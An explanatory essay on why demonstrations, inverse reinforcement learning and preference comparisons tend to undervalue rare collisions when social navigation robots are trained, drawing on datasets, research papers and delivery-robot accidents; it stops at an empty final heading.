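# Rare collisions in robot learning: why demonstrations and feedback undervalue them, and what can be done

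## How do robots learn to move among people, and how often do they hit anyone?

Social robot navigation is the problem of getting a mobile robot to its destination through spaces it shares with people, safely and without disturbing them. This includes avoiding collisions and, according to *Social robot navigation*, a review of learning-based methods (Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues, 2025), keeping a social distance, interpreting social cues and predicting how people will move. The field dates from the 1990s, when the robots RHINO and MINERVA worked as museum guides. Robots now also work in airports and shopping centres, and small wheeled ones carry groceries and takeaway meals along public pavements.

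Suppose such a delivery robot has to cross a busy shopping street. A family walks towards it four abreast, a man steps backwards out of a doorway while looking at his phone, and a child changes direction without warning. The robot has to turn its camera images and distance readings into a speed and a direction several times a second. Engineers call the rule that does this a policy. Programmers can write a policy by hand, but in the methods discussed here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it until the robot's movements satisfy some measure of good behaviour. That measure can come from demonstrations, from people's comparisons, or from a score that the robot tries to raise by trial and error.

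### Three sources of training

To give a demonstration, a person drives the robot down the street with a joystick while a computer records the sensor readings and the driver's actions. Behaviour cloning then trains the policy to reproduce the driver's action in each recorded situation. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to search for a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, under which the driver's choices would have been sensible. It then trains a policy to score well on that formula.

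Both methods are attractive because nobody has to write the formula. Karnan, Nair and colleagues argue in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* that people find it easier to demonstrate social navigation than to write a reward function that captures all its competing aims. This seems right, since most people could steer a robot politely around a group chatting outside a café, but very few could say how many centimetres of clearance are worth one second of delay.

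Comparisons are even easier for people to give. A person watches two clips of a robot passing a pedestrian and picks the better one. Preference learning uses many such choices to fit a reward function that scores the chosen clips higher than the rejected ones. The person needs no skill with a joystick and can judge movements that no human driver would produce.

Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, usually starts from a reward function that engineers wrote themselves. The function gives points for arriving, deducts points for hitting someone, and perhaps deducts a little for every second on the way. The policy tries out movements, and training makes the ones that led to higher totals more likely. Early in training the robot crashes constantly, so this normally happens in simulation. Alyassi and colleagues describe several ways to simulate the people around the robot. Some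 researchers use obstacles that move at constant speed. Others fill the scene with copies of the robot, all running the same policy, but Alyassi and colleagues think this is often a poor fit for social navigation because real people do not all behave alike. Others simulate a crowd whose members react to one another and, in some versions, to the robot.

Researchers also combine these methods. A reward function learned from people's comparisons can serve as the score in reinforcement learning, and some first clone a demonstrator's behavior and then refine the result in simulation.

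### Expected value

Reinforcement learning in its standard form looks for the policy with the highest expected value. This is the average over all possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A trip with only two possible outcomes is enough to show the arithmetic. Let a completed delivery score +1 and a collision with a pedestrian score −100, and let one trip in 10,000 end in a collision. (The numbers are invented.) The expected value of a trip is then

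0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (−100) = 0.9999 − 0.01 = 0.9899.

A robot that never hit anyone would average exactly 1, so the collisions lower this policy's score by about one per cent. A more careful policy that slows down at every doorway and never hits anyone, but loses 0.02 points per trip because it arrives late, has an expected value of 0.98. Training therefore selects the faster policy, despite its collisions. If the engineers set the penalty at −1,000 instead, the faster policy's expected value drops to 0.8999 and training selects the careful one.

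The choice between the two robots therefore depends on how bad a collision is and how often it happens. Somebody has to judge how bad it is, but the frequency should be recorded in the training data or in the accident statistics of robots already in use.

### What a set of demonstrations contains

SCAND is a public collection of the kind of demonstrations that behaviour cloning needs. Four people, including two of the researchers behind the dataset, drove a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot and a wheeled Clearpath Jackal around the campus of the University of Texas at Austin. They chose hours of heavy foot traffic, and on two game days they drove near the football stadium. The driver walked about two metres behind the robot with a joystick, and the robots went no faster than 1.6 and 2.0 metres per second, within the range of human walking. The dataset contains 8.7 hours of driving over 25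 miles, in 138 trajectories, with laser scans, camera images and every joystick command.

Karnan and colleagues tagged each trajectory with the social situations that occurred in it, using a list of twelve. The most common tag, moving with the flow of pedestrian traffic, was used 74 times. Driving on a sidewalk was tagged 57 times, passing a group in conversation 38 and crossing a street 34. Blind corners and cutting through a standing queue were the rarest, with six each. The list has no tag for touching a person or for a near miss, and the paper reports no contact with anyone. Minor contact may still have occurred during the 8.7 hours, but a researcher couldn't use the annotations to find it.

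Collisions would be surprising in SCAND because the drivers' task was to drive considerately, and they stood close enough to see trouble coming. The set is also too small to be likely to include such a rare event. If a robot hit someone on one trip in every 10,000, the chance of no collisions in 138 trips would be 98.6 per cent. Karnan and colleagues caution that, despite SCAND's variety, there may be novel interactions that occur less often.

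The recordings work well as training material for ordinary encounters. Karnan and colleagues cloned the drivers' behaviour and compared the resulting policy with move_base, a standard open-source navigation program that plans around obstacles but does not account for social norms. On recordings held back from training, they measured how far each planned path strayed from the human driver's path, using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between any point on one path and the nearest point on the other. The average was 1.25 for move_base and 0.26 for the cloned policy. They then had fourteen people meet the Spot indoors, once while standing in its way and once while walking towards it. The participants rated how safe they had felt on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average was 4.71 for the cloned policy and 2.89 for move_base.

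Both results concern normal passing. Even if a policy stays close to the human's path on average and fourteen volunteers feel safe around it, these results don't show how it would behave if a child ran out from behind a parked van.

Other collections are larger than SCAND, or record people walking instead of robots. Karnan and colleagues compare SCAND with six earlier real-world sets. The CoBot set covers 131 kilometres and 1,082 deployments of robots that drove themselves. The THÖR set is an hour recorded in a laboratory room of 8.4 by 18.8 metres, where the robot followed a fixed path and did not adjust to the people around it. Karnan and colleagues compare the sets by distance, duration, sensors and location but not by contacts, and they mention no contact with a person in any of them. Alyassi and colleagues describe MuSoHu, which holds 100 kilometres of data from people who walked about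 with sensors on a helmet and had a lifetime's practice at not bumping into others. They mention no contact with a person in that set either.

### Collisions on real pavements

Robots at work do hit people. On 22 September 2023, a Starship Technologies delivery robot knocked down Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, according to her lawsuit. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong*, citing court records, reports that the robot crossed in front of her, then reversed into her lower leg as she tried to walk behind it. According to the police report cited in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, the robot started to drive off, then reversed towards her again while she was still on the ground. Starship disputes liability. *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene*, in the Serbian newspaper Kurir, reports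 that the company's lawyers argue that Perez contributed to her own injuries and that some of her health problems predated the accident. It gives February 2027 as the date of the first hearing.

The suit also names an unidentified remote operator, who allegedly either failed to step in or steered the robot backwards into her, so it is unclear whether software or a person chose the movement. More generally, many commercial robots steer largely by conventional planning software rather than a learned policy, and accident reports seldom identify the component at fault. These cases are therefore evidence that collisions happen, but only weak evidence about the effects of any training method.

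A delivery robot in Jersey City hit Conor Shannon as he rode his bicycle, breaking his shoulder and injuring his head, according to News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026). Low speed only partly protects people. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, cites crash tests showing that a 60-kilogram robot travelling at 11 kilometres an hour could cause severe injuries, especially to children.

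In the most recent case, the robot touched no one, so a count of pedestrians struck by robots would leave it out. On the evening of 26 October 2026, a Starship robot entered a junction in Tallinn in front of a city bus, against a red light according to the bus driver. The driver braked hard and standing passengers fell. Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026), a news agency report, gives the transport company's figure of up to nine people hurt and adds that the impact flung the robot across the road, after which it drove away. The injuries may have been mild. In *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, from the Estonian public broadcaster's ERR News, a board member of the transport company says that no passenger indicated a need for an ambulance and that one later complained about their health.

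Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, told reporters that such incidents are rare and that robots had crossed this junction successfully more than 4,000 times. He may well be right that they are rare. Rarity also makes the problem hard, because an engineer studying that junction would have had thousands of good crossings to learn from before the bad one.

### Why there is no collision rate

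Calculating a collision rate requires a count of collisions and a measure of exposure, such as trips or miles, for the same robots over the same period. Public figures for pavement robots nearly always lack one of the two. Aaviksoo gave Starship's total exposure as 11 million deliveries and 24 million kilometres, but without a count of contacts with people, so a rate can't be calculated from these figures. Dividing the accidents known from the press by 24 million kilometres would count only those that happened to come to the attention of a journalist, a court or the police.

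The AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies* page shows how haphazard that is. It lists four incidents: the Arizona case, a scuffed car bumper in Texas, a robot that a freight train ran over in Oregon, and one that got stuck in a planter and fell down stairs in Los Angeles. The Arizona entry is dated 19 September 2024, when 404 Media made the police report available, almost a year after Perez fell. If nobody had requested the report, there might have been no public record of the case until the lawsuit. The page doesn't say how far the robots have driven.

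Reports from Chicago also don't show how often delivery robots hit people. About 100 robots from two companies work there, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, and in 2026 one from each company drove into the glass of a bus shelter, on consecutive days. Nobody was hurt. In CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*, Serve Robotics said its robots had made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without "a single serious incident", but did not define "serious". The organiser of a petition against the robots said people had reported hundreds of incidents to him, but not how many involved contact. In CBS News' *Second delivery robot crashes into bus shelter, this time in Old Town*, Coco Robotics said its robots had travelled more than one million miles and that none had previously hit "a structure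 like this", a claim that does not cover pedestrians.

During a pilot of more than 6,500 trips, Starship reported three collisions to the transport department in Washington, D.C. (WTOP, 2018), or roughly one per 2,200 trips. In all three, a motor vehicle struck the robot, so no pedestrians were reported hit. However, the company supplied the count, the robots moved at little more than two miles an hour, and 6,500 trips are too few to distinguish a robot that hits someone once every 10,000 trips from one that does so once every million.

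Robotaxi companies show that better records are possible. In the release notes for its safety data hub, Waymo (2025) lists crashes and miles driven in each city, so anyone can work out a rate. But it did not compare Atlanta, which had no reported crashes, or Mountain View, which had two, with its benchmarks, because its cars had driven too few miles there. Simulated tests of pavement robots do give collision rates, but only for simulated pedestrians.

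Contacts are rare partly because pedestrians avoid the robots. Observers for *Robots Among Us*, a university study of delivery robots, found that people tended to walk around the machines or change direction. A low number of contacts may therefore reflect the agility of the public as much as the quality of the robot, and it is a poor measure of the risk to people who cannot step aside quickly. Few observational studies of robots and pedestrians exist, according to *Sharing the Sidewalk*, a study of a pilot in Pittsburgh by Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues.

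### Where the danger can get lost

For the robot on the shopping street, collisions are therefore serious and evidently uncommon, but their exact frequency is unknown. Training can fail to account for them at three points.

The data a robot learns from may not contain any collisions. Demonstrations of considerate driving include none, and they include few of the awkward half-seconds before a collision. More recordings of the same kind would mostly add uneventful walking.

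The labels may not show how bad a collision is. If a person compares two clips and neither shows a collision, their choice gives no direct information about collisions. If one clip does show a collision, the choice records which clip was better but not by how much, so a collision that brushes someone's sleeve can get the same label as one that breaks their hip.

Standard training weighs each event by how often it occurs, so rare collisions may have little influence on what a robot learns, even when the data include them and the penalty for them is sensible. A few seconds saved on 9,999 trips can outweigh one injured pedestrian. A larger penalty corrects this only if collisions occur often enough in training for the penalty to affect the policy.

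## What can demonstrations teach a robot about collisions?

A robot that learns only from considerate drivers, like those on the Austin campus, sees few examples of how to get out of a dangerous position, because such drivers seldom get into one. It can work out that the drivers avoided hitting people, but it can't easily work out how bad they thought a collision would be. These are separate problems, so a robot could learn to recover from every dangerous position and still pass as close to a pedestrian as to a litter bin.

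### How small errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy is driving the delivery robot down the shopping street, and the people who recorded the demonstrations always kept about a metre from the shopfronts. A reflection in a window makes the policy steer slightly too far left, and the robot is now 80 centimetres from the glass. The drivers were rarely this close, so the policy was trained on few examples of this situation, and its next command is likely to be a little worse. At 50 centimetres there are no examples at all. The neural network still produces a command, but no demonstration has influenced what that command should be. A human driver would have steered back after the first error, but the demonstrators rarely made that error, so they rarely recorded the correction. If a shop door now opens, the robot meets it at a distance and an angle that no demonstrator had to deal with.

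The problem is as old as the method: *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces it back to a paper from 1988. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard estimate of how bad it can get. Let T be the number of decisions on a trip, and let ε be the probability that the policy and the expert choose different actions, measured in situations that the expert encountered. If one error had no effect on the next, the policy would make Tε errors per trip on average. In the worst case, however, the first error takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar and every later decision is wrong too. An error on the first step then spoils T decisions, an error on the second spoils T − 1, and so on. Each of these has a probability of about ε, so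 the total is roughly

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ T²ε / 2.

The proven upper limit on errors per trip is T²ε. A robot that makes ten decisions a second for one minute has T = 600. If ε is 1 in 10,000, it would make 0.06 errors per trip without compounding, but the limit allows for 36. Doubling the length of the trip doubles the first figure and quadruples the second. Ross and colleagues point out that for some problems the number of errors does grow with the square of the trip's length. The limit is still a worst case, and on a wide, empty pavement many errors probably do no harm.

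This reasoning counts each action as right or wrong, which suits a game with four buttons better than a robot whose speed and direction vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that continuous actions can make the problem worse, with error growing exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even if the expert moves smoothly and consistently and the physical system is stable, so that the effects of a push die away by themselves. The proof uses pairs of systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the recordings. A policy that imitates the expert well makes one of the two unstable. The result covers every algorithm that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth, deterministic policy, including inverse reinforcement learning if the policy gets no practice. Simchowitz and colleagues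 built these systems to be difficult, so the theorem doesn't show that pavement robots drift exponentially. But it does mean that a low error on held-back recordings, like the one Karnan and colleagues measured for their cloned policy, can't rule out exponential drift.

Some popular techniques reduce the drift. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their difficult systems, a plain cloned network accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which produces each action by gradually refining random noise, did better, and policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better still. Among pedestrians, however, a robot that commits to eight actions at ten per second can't react to anything new for 0.8 seconds, during which it travels almost 1.3 metres if it is moving at 1.6 metres per second. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain cloning works well if the recordings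 cover enough variation around the expert's usual path. Considerate drivers don't naturally produce such recordings, because they would have to steer off course on purpose.

DAgger, the remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, collects the missing examples by letting the policy drive. The policy first learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The policy trains again on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. The extra cost now grows as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, as when the robot drifts towards a shopfront, u is small. The expert may not be able to recover if the robot accelerates half a metre from a child. In the worst case, u grows with T and DAgger loses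 its advantage over plain cloning.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart racing game and Super Mario Bros., where failures injure no one. On a real pavement, the robot would have to get into dangerous situations near people before the expert could label the correct actions. In *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, Pérez-D'Arpino, Liu and colleagues (2020) cite the danger of unsafe actions in unfamiliar situations as a limitation of imitation, and train their robot by trial and error in simulation instead. Training on recorded failures is another option.

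### Many penalties explain the same path

Inverse reinforcement learning may help with the coverage problem, because a robot that knew what the drivers wanted could plan sensibly in places they never went. But it has trouble inferring how severe a penalty the drivers place on a collision. Suppose a driver could steer straight through a group of people in conversation, and certainly hit someone, but instead takes a detour that takes five seconds longer. The robot can infer only that the driver considers a collision worse than a five-second delay. A penalty equivalent to six seconds and one equivalent to six million are both consistent with that choice, and watching a thousand more drivers make the same detour would not narrow the range.

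The difference doesn't matter on that street, since both penalties lead to the detour. It matters once the robot meets a choice the drivers never faced, such as a gap that would save 20 seconds but carries a 1 per cent chance of hitting someone. The expected loss is 0.06 seconds with a penalty of six seconds, so the robot goes, but 60,000 seconds with a penalty of six million, so it waits.

This ambiguity is normal. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, note that a set of demonstrations is usually consistent with an infinite number of reward functions. They keep a probability distribution over many reward functions and look for a policy that balances average performance against conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average outcome across a chosen worst share of possible reward functions, not of possible accidents. The resulting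 policy can be safer than the demonstrations, but it can only guard against penalties that the distribution includes. If the engineers' starting assumptions exclude penalties above ten seconds, demonstrations of five-second detours will not correct those assumptions, however many the robot sees.

### The carefulness experiment

Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, propose a way to recover the missing information about how severe a collision would be. People become more careful when they think something terrible might happen, and an algorithm could use this care as evidence of severity. For example, an operator might slow a robot down near a person without changing its route.

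Their test takes place in a gridworld, a board of four by six squares on which a player moves one square at a time. A cliff runs along one edge, with the goal at the end of it. Falling off the cliff ends the game with a very large penalty, reaching the goal ends it with a medium-sized reward, and every move carries a small penalty. Sometimes the player goes in a random direction instead of the chosen one. For each move, the player also picks a level of carefulness, c. The chosen move happens with probability 1 − 2^(−c), which is 50 per cent at c = 1, about 97 per cent at c = 5 and about 99.9 per cent at c = 10. The penalty for the move rises linearly with c.

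As a baseline, Hanslope and Aitchison gave 10,000 rollouts, or complete plays of the game, to an existing method that ignores carefulness. It found the cliff and the goal but, in their words, "massively underestimates" the penalty for falling. The method is guaranteed to recover the true reward function from unlimited data, so it failed because it had too few rollouts.

The reason is that the baseline assumes players choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), so they sometimes choose bad ones. Q is the total reward the player can expect after the action, and β describes how consistently the player picks the best action. If β is 1, an action that is 9.2 points worse than the best one is about 10,000 times less likely, and an action that is 20 points worse is about 485 million times less likely. Ten thousand rollouts might contain a few mistakes of the first kind but almost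 certainly none of the second, so the baseline can hardly use them to distinguish a penalty of 20 from a penalty of 1,000. It learns how bad the cliff is from how rarely players step off it. A pavement robot that learned the same way would need enough demonstrations of drivers hitting people to estimate how bad a collision is.

Hanslope and Aitchison then gave the player 14 levels of carefulness and computed the optimal way to play. The optimal player is more careful near the cliff and often moves away from it. Their algorithm used 100 rollouts of this player to search for reward functions that would make the player's choices optimal. It selected the one under which those choices beat the next-best alternatives by the widest total margin, and this recovered the severity of the fall.

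For the human version, one of the two researchers played ten rollouts with the arrow keys. Holding a key down for longer made the move more reliable but increased its penalty. People don't play perfectly, so Hanslope and Aitchison used a second algorithm that tolerates mistakes. It penalises a reward function according to how much better other actions would have been than the ones the player preferred. The inferred rewards varied considerably, but they again captured how severe the fall was.

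The comparison with the baseline does not show that carefulness makes learning a hundred or a thousand times more efficient, because moves in the baseline's world never went astray and its player followed a different rule. Some of the recovered severity may also come from the main algorithm's maximum reward of 1,000, since a method that looks for wide margins tends to favour large values, and the paper reports only one setting. More importantly, the world had only 24 squares, the only human player already understood the game and the theory, and the player stated the level of care with every move. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest that future work could infer the level of care from the speed of people's actions.

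### The price of lower risk

The idea behind the experiment doesn't depend on cliffs. Care reveals severity because it buys a lower risk at a price. Suppose a driver slows the robot down before a blind doorway. This costs 5 seconds and cuts the chance of a collision from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a reduction of 0.0009. (The numbers are invented.) If a collision is as bad as losing C seconds, slowing down saves 0.0009 × C seconds on average. A driver who thinks this is worth 5 seconds must believe that

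0.0009 × C ≥ 5, so C ≥ 5 / 0.0009 ≈ 5,600 seconds.

The detour around the group also took five extra seconds, but it only showed that a collision is worse than losing five seconds. Slowing down at the doorway shows that a collision is worse than losing about an hour and a half, because the driver gave up the same five seconds to remove a much smaller risk.

The 5,600 seconds are a minimum, since the driver might have been willing to spend far more time to avoid a collision. We can only get an upper limit from a precaution the driver declined. If the same driver refuses to spend another 5 seconds to cut the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, avoiding a collision is worth at most about 56,000 seconds, or 15 hours, to that driver.

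In the gridworld these limits lie close together, because each extra unit of carefulness halves the chance of a slip. Let k be the price of one unit, D the penalty for falling and q the chance that a slip goes over the edge. A player who chooses level c has paid k for the last unit, which saved 2^(−c) × q × D, and has refused to pay k for the next one, which would have saved half as much. Ignoring the effects on later moves, this gives

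k × 2^c ≤ q × D ≤ k × 2^(c+1).

If k is 1, q is a quarter and the player chooses c = 10, the penalty lies between 4,096 and 8,192. One careful move therefore narrows the penalty to within a factor of two, without anybody falling. If the player is already at the highest level, the move gives only the lower limit.

Engineers who write the reward function by hand have to decide how heavily to penalize a collision relative to time taken. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues deducted 1 point for a collision and 0.001 for each time step, so one collision lowered the reward as much as 1,000 time steps. The deduction was the same whether the robot hit a pedestrian or a wall.

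### When the demonstrator misjudges the risk

The calculation at the doorway used the true probabilities, but drivers act on the probabilities they believe. *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) models a driver's perceived risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by its cost. If this is right, a robot can infer only the product from a driver's behaviour, so if it assumes the wrong value for one factor, it will infer the wrong value for the other.

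Suppose the driver at the doorway underestimates both risks tenfold and thinks that slowing down cuts the chance of a collision from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. If the driver still gives up 5 seconds to slow down, they must consider a collision at least as bad as losing 56,000 seconds. An algorithm that uses the true probabilities calculates a minimum of only 5,600. If the driver overestimates the risks instead, the algorithm's minimum is too high and the robot may become needlessly cautious. The worst case for pedestrians is a driver who doesn't notice the doorway at all. This driver doesn't slow down, and the algorithm, which can't distinguish inattention from indifference, infers that the driver considers a collision less bad than losing 5,600 seconds.

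Real drivers brake late for different reasons, which are hard to tell apart in a recording. *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025) describes drivers with low sensitivity to risk who reacted late when a rear-end collision threatened or during a lane change. In its model, these drivers gather evidence of danger more slowly and need more of it before they act. Slow gathering of evidence has more to do with perception than with how much a driver minds a crash. Some researchers try to infer a demonstrator's beliefs and goals together; *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites several such methods. Inferring both is more realistic, but it adds a second unknown to a problem that already had too many solutions.

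### Care in real driving and walking

Most work on real recordings tries to infer what experts refuse to do, not how much they would give up to avoid it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An algorithm is given the reward function and finds the best route to the goal. If the route crosses an area that the experts never enter, the algorithm marks that area as forbidden and plans again, until its routes resemble theirs. *How To Not Drive* (2021) adapts this idea to driving.

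*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) applied its own version of constraint learning to drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. The method learned which combinations of speed and following distance drivers avoid. This is a real form of care, since keeping a larger gap takes more time but lowers the risk of a crash. But the constraint only has to hold on average, and Liu and colleagues explain that such a constraint permits very harmful situations as long as they are unlikely enough. That makes it much less useful for a robot among pedestrians. Gaurav and colleagues also expect that, if the demonstrations were flawed, their method would learn a different constraint that made the flawed behaviour look optimal. For example, it would learn from motorists who habitually drive too close that doing so is acceptable.

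*DRIVE* (2025) penalizes movements more the less likely they are in expert driving, but rarity is a poor guide to severity. Competent drivers almost never mount a traffic island or run over a child, so a method based on frequency can't determine which is worse.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) introduces the newest method, which needs no unsafe recordings. It first learns from the demonstrations how the system moves, then generates nearby behaviour that would have earned a higher reward than the expert's. Since the expert passed up this reward, the algorithm treats the behaviour as a probable violation of an unknown limit. In simulated robot control tasks, this recovered the limits better than earlier methods that also learn from fixed recordings. The method shows where the limit lies but gives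 little information about how bad it would be to cross it, because the reward the expert gave up is again only a lower bound on the harm.

Researchers have also inferred reward functions from recordings of people walking. *Integrated decision-control for social robot autonomous navigation considering nonlinear dynamics model* uses a public dataset that gives each pedestrian's position every 0.4 seconds. *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments* (2023), a review, describes work that learned how pedestrians and vehicles avoid each other from their distances, speeds and headings. These recordings at least show people protecting themselves. But in the first dataset, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 56 centimetres between recorded positions, so a sudden flinch may appear in only one or two of them. Close encounters are also scarce. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific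 Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) found 411 interactions between pedestrians and self-driving cars in a large driving dataset, and 2,404 with cars driven by people. These were enough to train a model of pedestrians, but too few for a large-scale safety analysis.

*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) provides the best evidence that real behaviour contains information about the severity of collisions. It models how human drivers avoid crashes, with an explicit penalty for colliding. Even small changes to this penalty made the model's predictions fit human behaviour substantially worse, while small changes to most other settings had little effect. So drivers' reactions do seem to narrow down how bad they consider a crash, at least if the rest of the model is right. Someone who made different assumptions about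 what the drivers saw and expected might infer a different penalty from the same behaviour.

For pavement robots, a first attempt could use existing recordings. A researcher could use SCAND's joystick commands to measure how much the drivers slowed down near people or at blind corners, and how many seconds this added, though some of the delay would reflect politeness or a blocked path. But nobody knows how likely a collision was with or without slowing down, or how likely the drivers thought it was, so the researcher couldn't work out how much delay they would accept for a given reduction in risk. An experimenter can avoid this problem by stating the probabilities and asking people to choose between risky options.

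## Can people's comparisons of robot behaviour show how bad a collision is?

People could show how bad they think a collision is by choosing between stated risks, but in preference learning they usually have the easier task of judging which of two clips is better. In *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, Wang, Wang and Min (2022) present what they believe is the first use of active preference learning in social navigation. In active preference learning, an algorithm picks the questions as it learns. To collect varied behaviour for their method, FAPL, the researchers drove a simulated robot through 500 demonstrations with a keyboard and also had it explore by itself, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Ten students and professionals in robotics then made 1,500 comparisons between short segments of this behaviour. They could prefer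 one segment or call the pair a tie, but they couldn't indicate how much better one was. A neural network learned a reward function from their answers, and the robot trained on that function by trial and error.

In simulated scenes with five pedestrians, the robot trained with FAPL spent 1.8 per cent of its time within 30 centimetres of somebody, compared with 13.7 per cent for SARL, an earlier method with a hand-written reward function. With fifteen pedestrians, the figures were 4.8 and 25.1 per cent. Ten young volunteers also walked around a real robot, and those who had spent more than two seconds close to it found FAPL more comfortable and natural than SARL. Comparisons can evidently teach a robot to keep its distance, but whether they can also teach it how bad a collision is depends on how the algorithm turns people's choices into numbers.

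### The Bradley-Terry model

FAPL, like most preference learning, uses the Bradley-Terry model. The chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (V(A) − V(B))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

V is the value of a clip, normally the sum of its rewards, and β describes how consistently people choose the better clip. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If β is 1, people choose between equally good clips at random, prefer a clip that is 1 point better 73 per cent of the time, and one that is 2 points better 88 per cent of the time. The algorithm works backwards from these percentages, so if 73 per cent of people prefer A, it infers that A is 1 point better.

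This works well for small differences, such as a slightly wider berth around a pushchair, but badly for collisions, because the sigmoid flattens out for large gaps. People choose the worse clip about once in 150 comparisons when the gap is 5 points, and about once in 22,000 when it is 10.

Suppose that all 1,500 comparisons in a study like FAPL were between a collision and a safe pass, and that the raters always preferred the safe pass. If the true gap were 5 points, we would expect about ten mistakes, and the chance of seeing no mistakes would be roughly 1 in 24,000, so a perfect record would rule out a gap of 5. But the chance of a perfect record is 93 per cent if the gap is 10 and practically 100 per cent if it is 1,000, so the raters' answers would be almost no help in choosing between those two penalties.

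The gap that best fits a perfect record is infinite. Training never reaches it, because the labels have less influence as the gap grows, and engineers usually stop after a fixed number of steps or discourage the network from producing extreme values. The final penalty then depends partly on technical settings that nobody chose with injuries in mind. A training objective that concentrates on the worst outcomes would use the same arbitrary penalty.

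Raters could also compare collisions with one another. They might prefer a brushed sleeve to a bruise, and a bruise to a fall, and the algorithm could add up the gaps. But each step has to be small enough that people sometimes disagree about it. A total gap of 1,000 points would take 500 steps of 2 points each. FAPL also tends to avoid questions with obvious answers, because it selects the pairs whose answers are hardest to predict from its current model. This saves the raters effort, but once the model has learned that a safe pass beats a collision, FAPL is unlikely to ask about collisions again.

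*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that if raters never made mistakes, even unlimited comparisons would reveal only the order of the clips. Raters' mistakes can also reveal how much better one clip is than another, but only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly and the data are unlimited. A robot needs this information to decide how much risk of a collision is worth taking to arrive on time.

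The same problem exists outside robotics. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no algorithm restricted to such comparisons can reliably find the language model that people like best, because the comparisons don't show whether fixing a factual error in one answer matters more than improving the style of another. They collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for better responses, and training with these produced better results than training with comparisons alone. Researchers could also ask what people would pay to avoid a collision, but a stranger's broken hip is much harder to price than a well-written paragraph.

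### What raters notice in a clip

People also make mistakes because they overlook things. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes between clips that are hard to compare because they are about equally good and those where the difference is hard to see. Suppose a robot passes ten centimetres behind a child in one clip and a metre behind in the other, but a lamp post hides the child's back. If raters split evenly, the Bradley-Terry model treats the clips as equally good.

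More labels don't solve this, because the data show only the product of the gap and the attention people paid to it. A large gap that people barely notice therefore looks the same as a small one that they see clearly. In Xing's analysis, halving the attention also quadruples the number of labels an algorithm needs to tell which clip is better. Response times could help, since in a dataset of perceptual judgements they contained information about the size of the gap that single choices lacked. They may be less useful for distinguishing a bad collision from a catastrophic one, because people would probably spot both immediately.

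Another difficulty is that a clip can end before the collision. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, the car avoids a crash and gets only a scrape. If a clip's value is the sum of its rewards, the first is better because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably choose the second.

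Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how much worse the decisions were than the best available ones. In a gridworld, the regret model predicted human preferences better than the standard model did and led to policies that fitted people's preferences better.

This could matter a great deal for rare collisions. If the delivery robot speeds past a blind doorway and nobody comes out, a rater who judges by outcomes sees a quick, successful trip, while one who judges by decisions marks the robot down. The second rater's label therefore contains some information about the risk of a collision, even though none happened. However, the human study used a gridworld with no element of chance, so it couldn't show how people judge a lucky escape. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the design of the questions can influence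 which they do. To judge the decision, a rater must also notice the doorway and have some idea of how often people walk out of it.

### Comparing risks instead of clips

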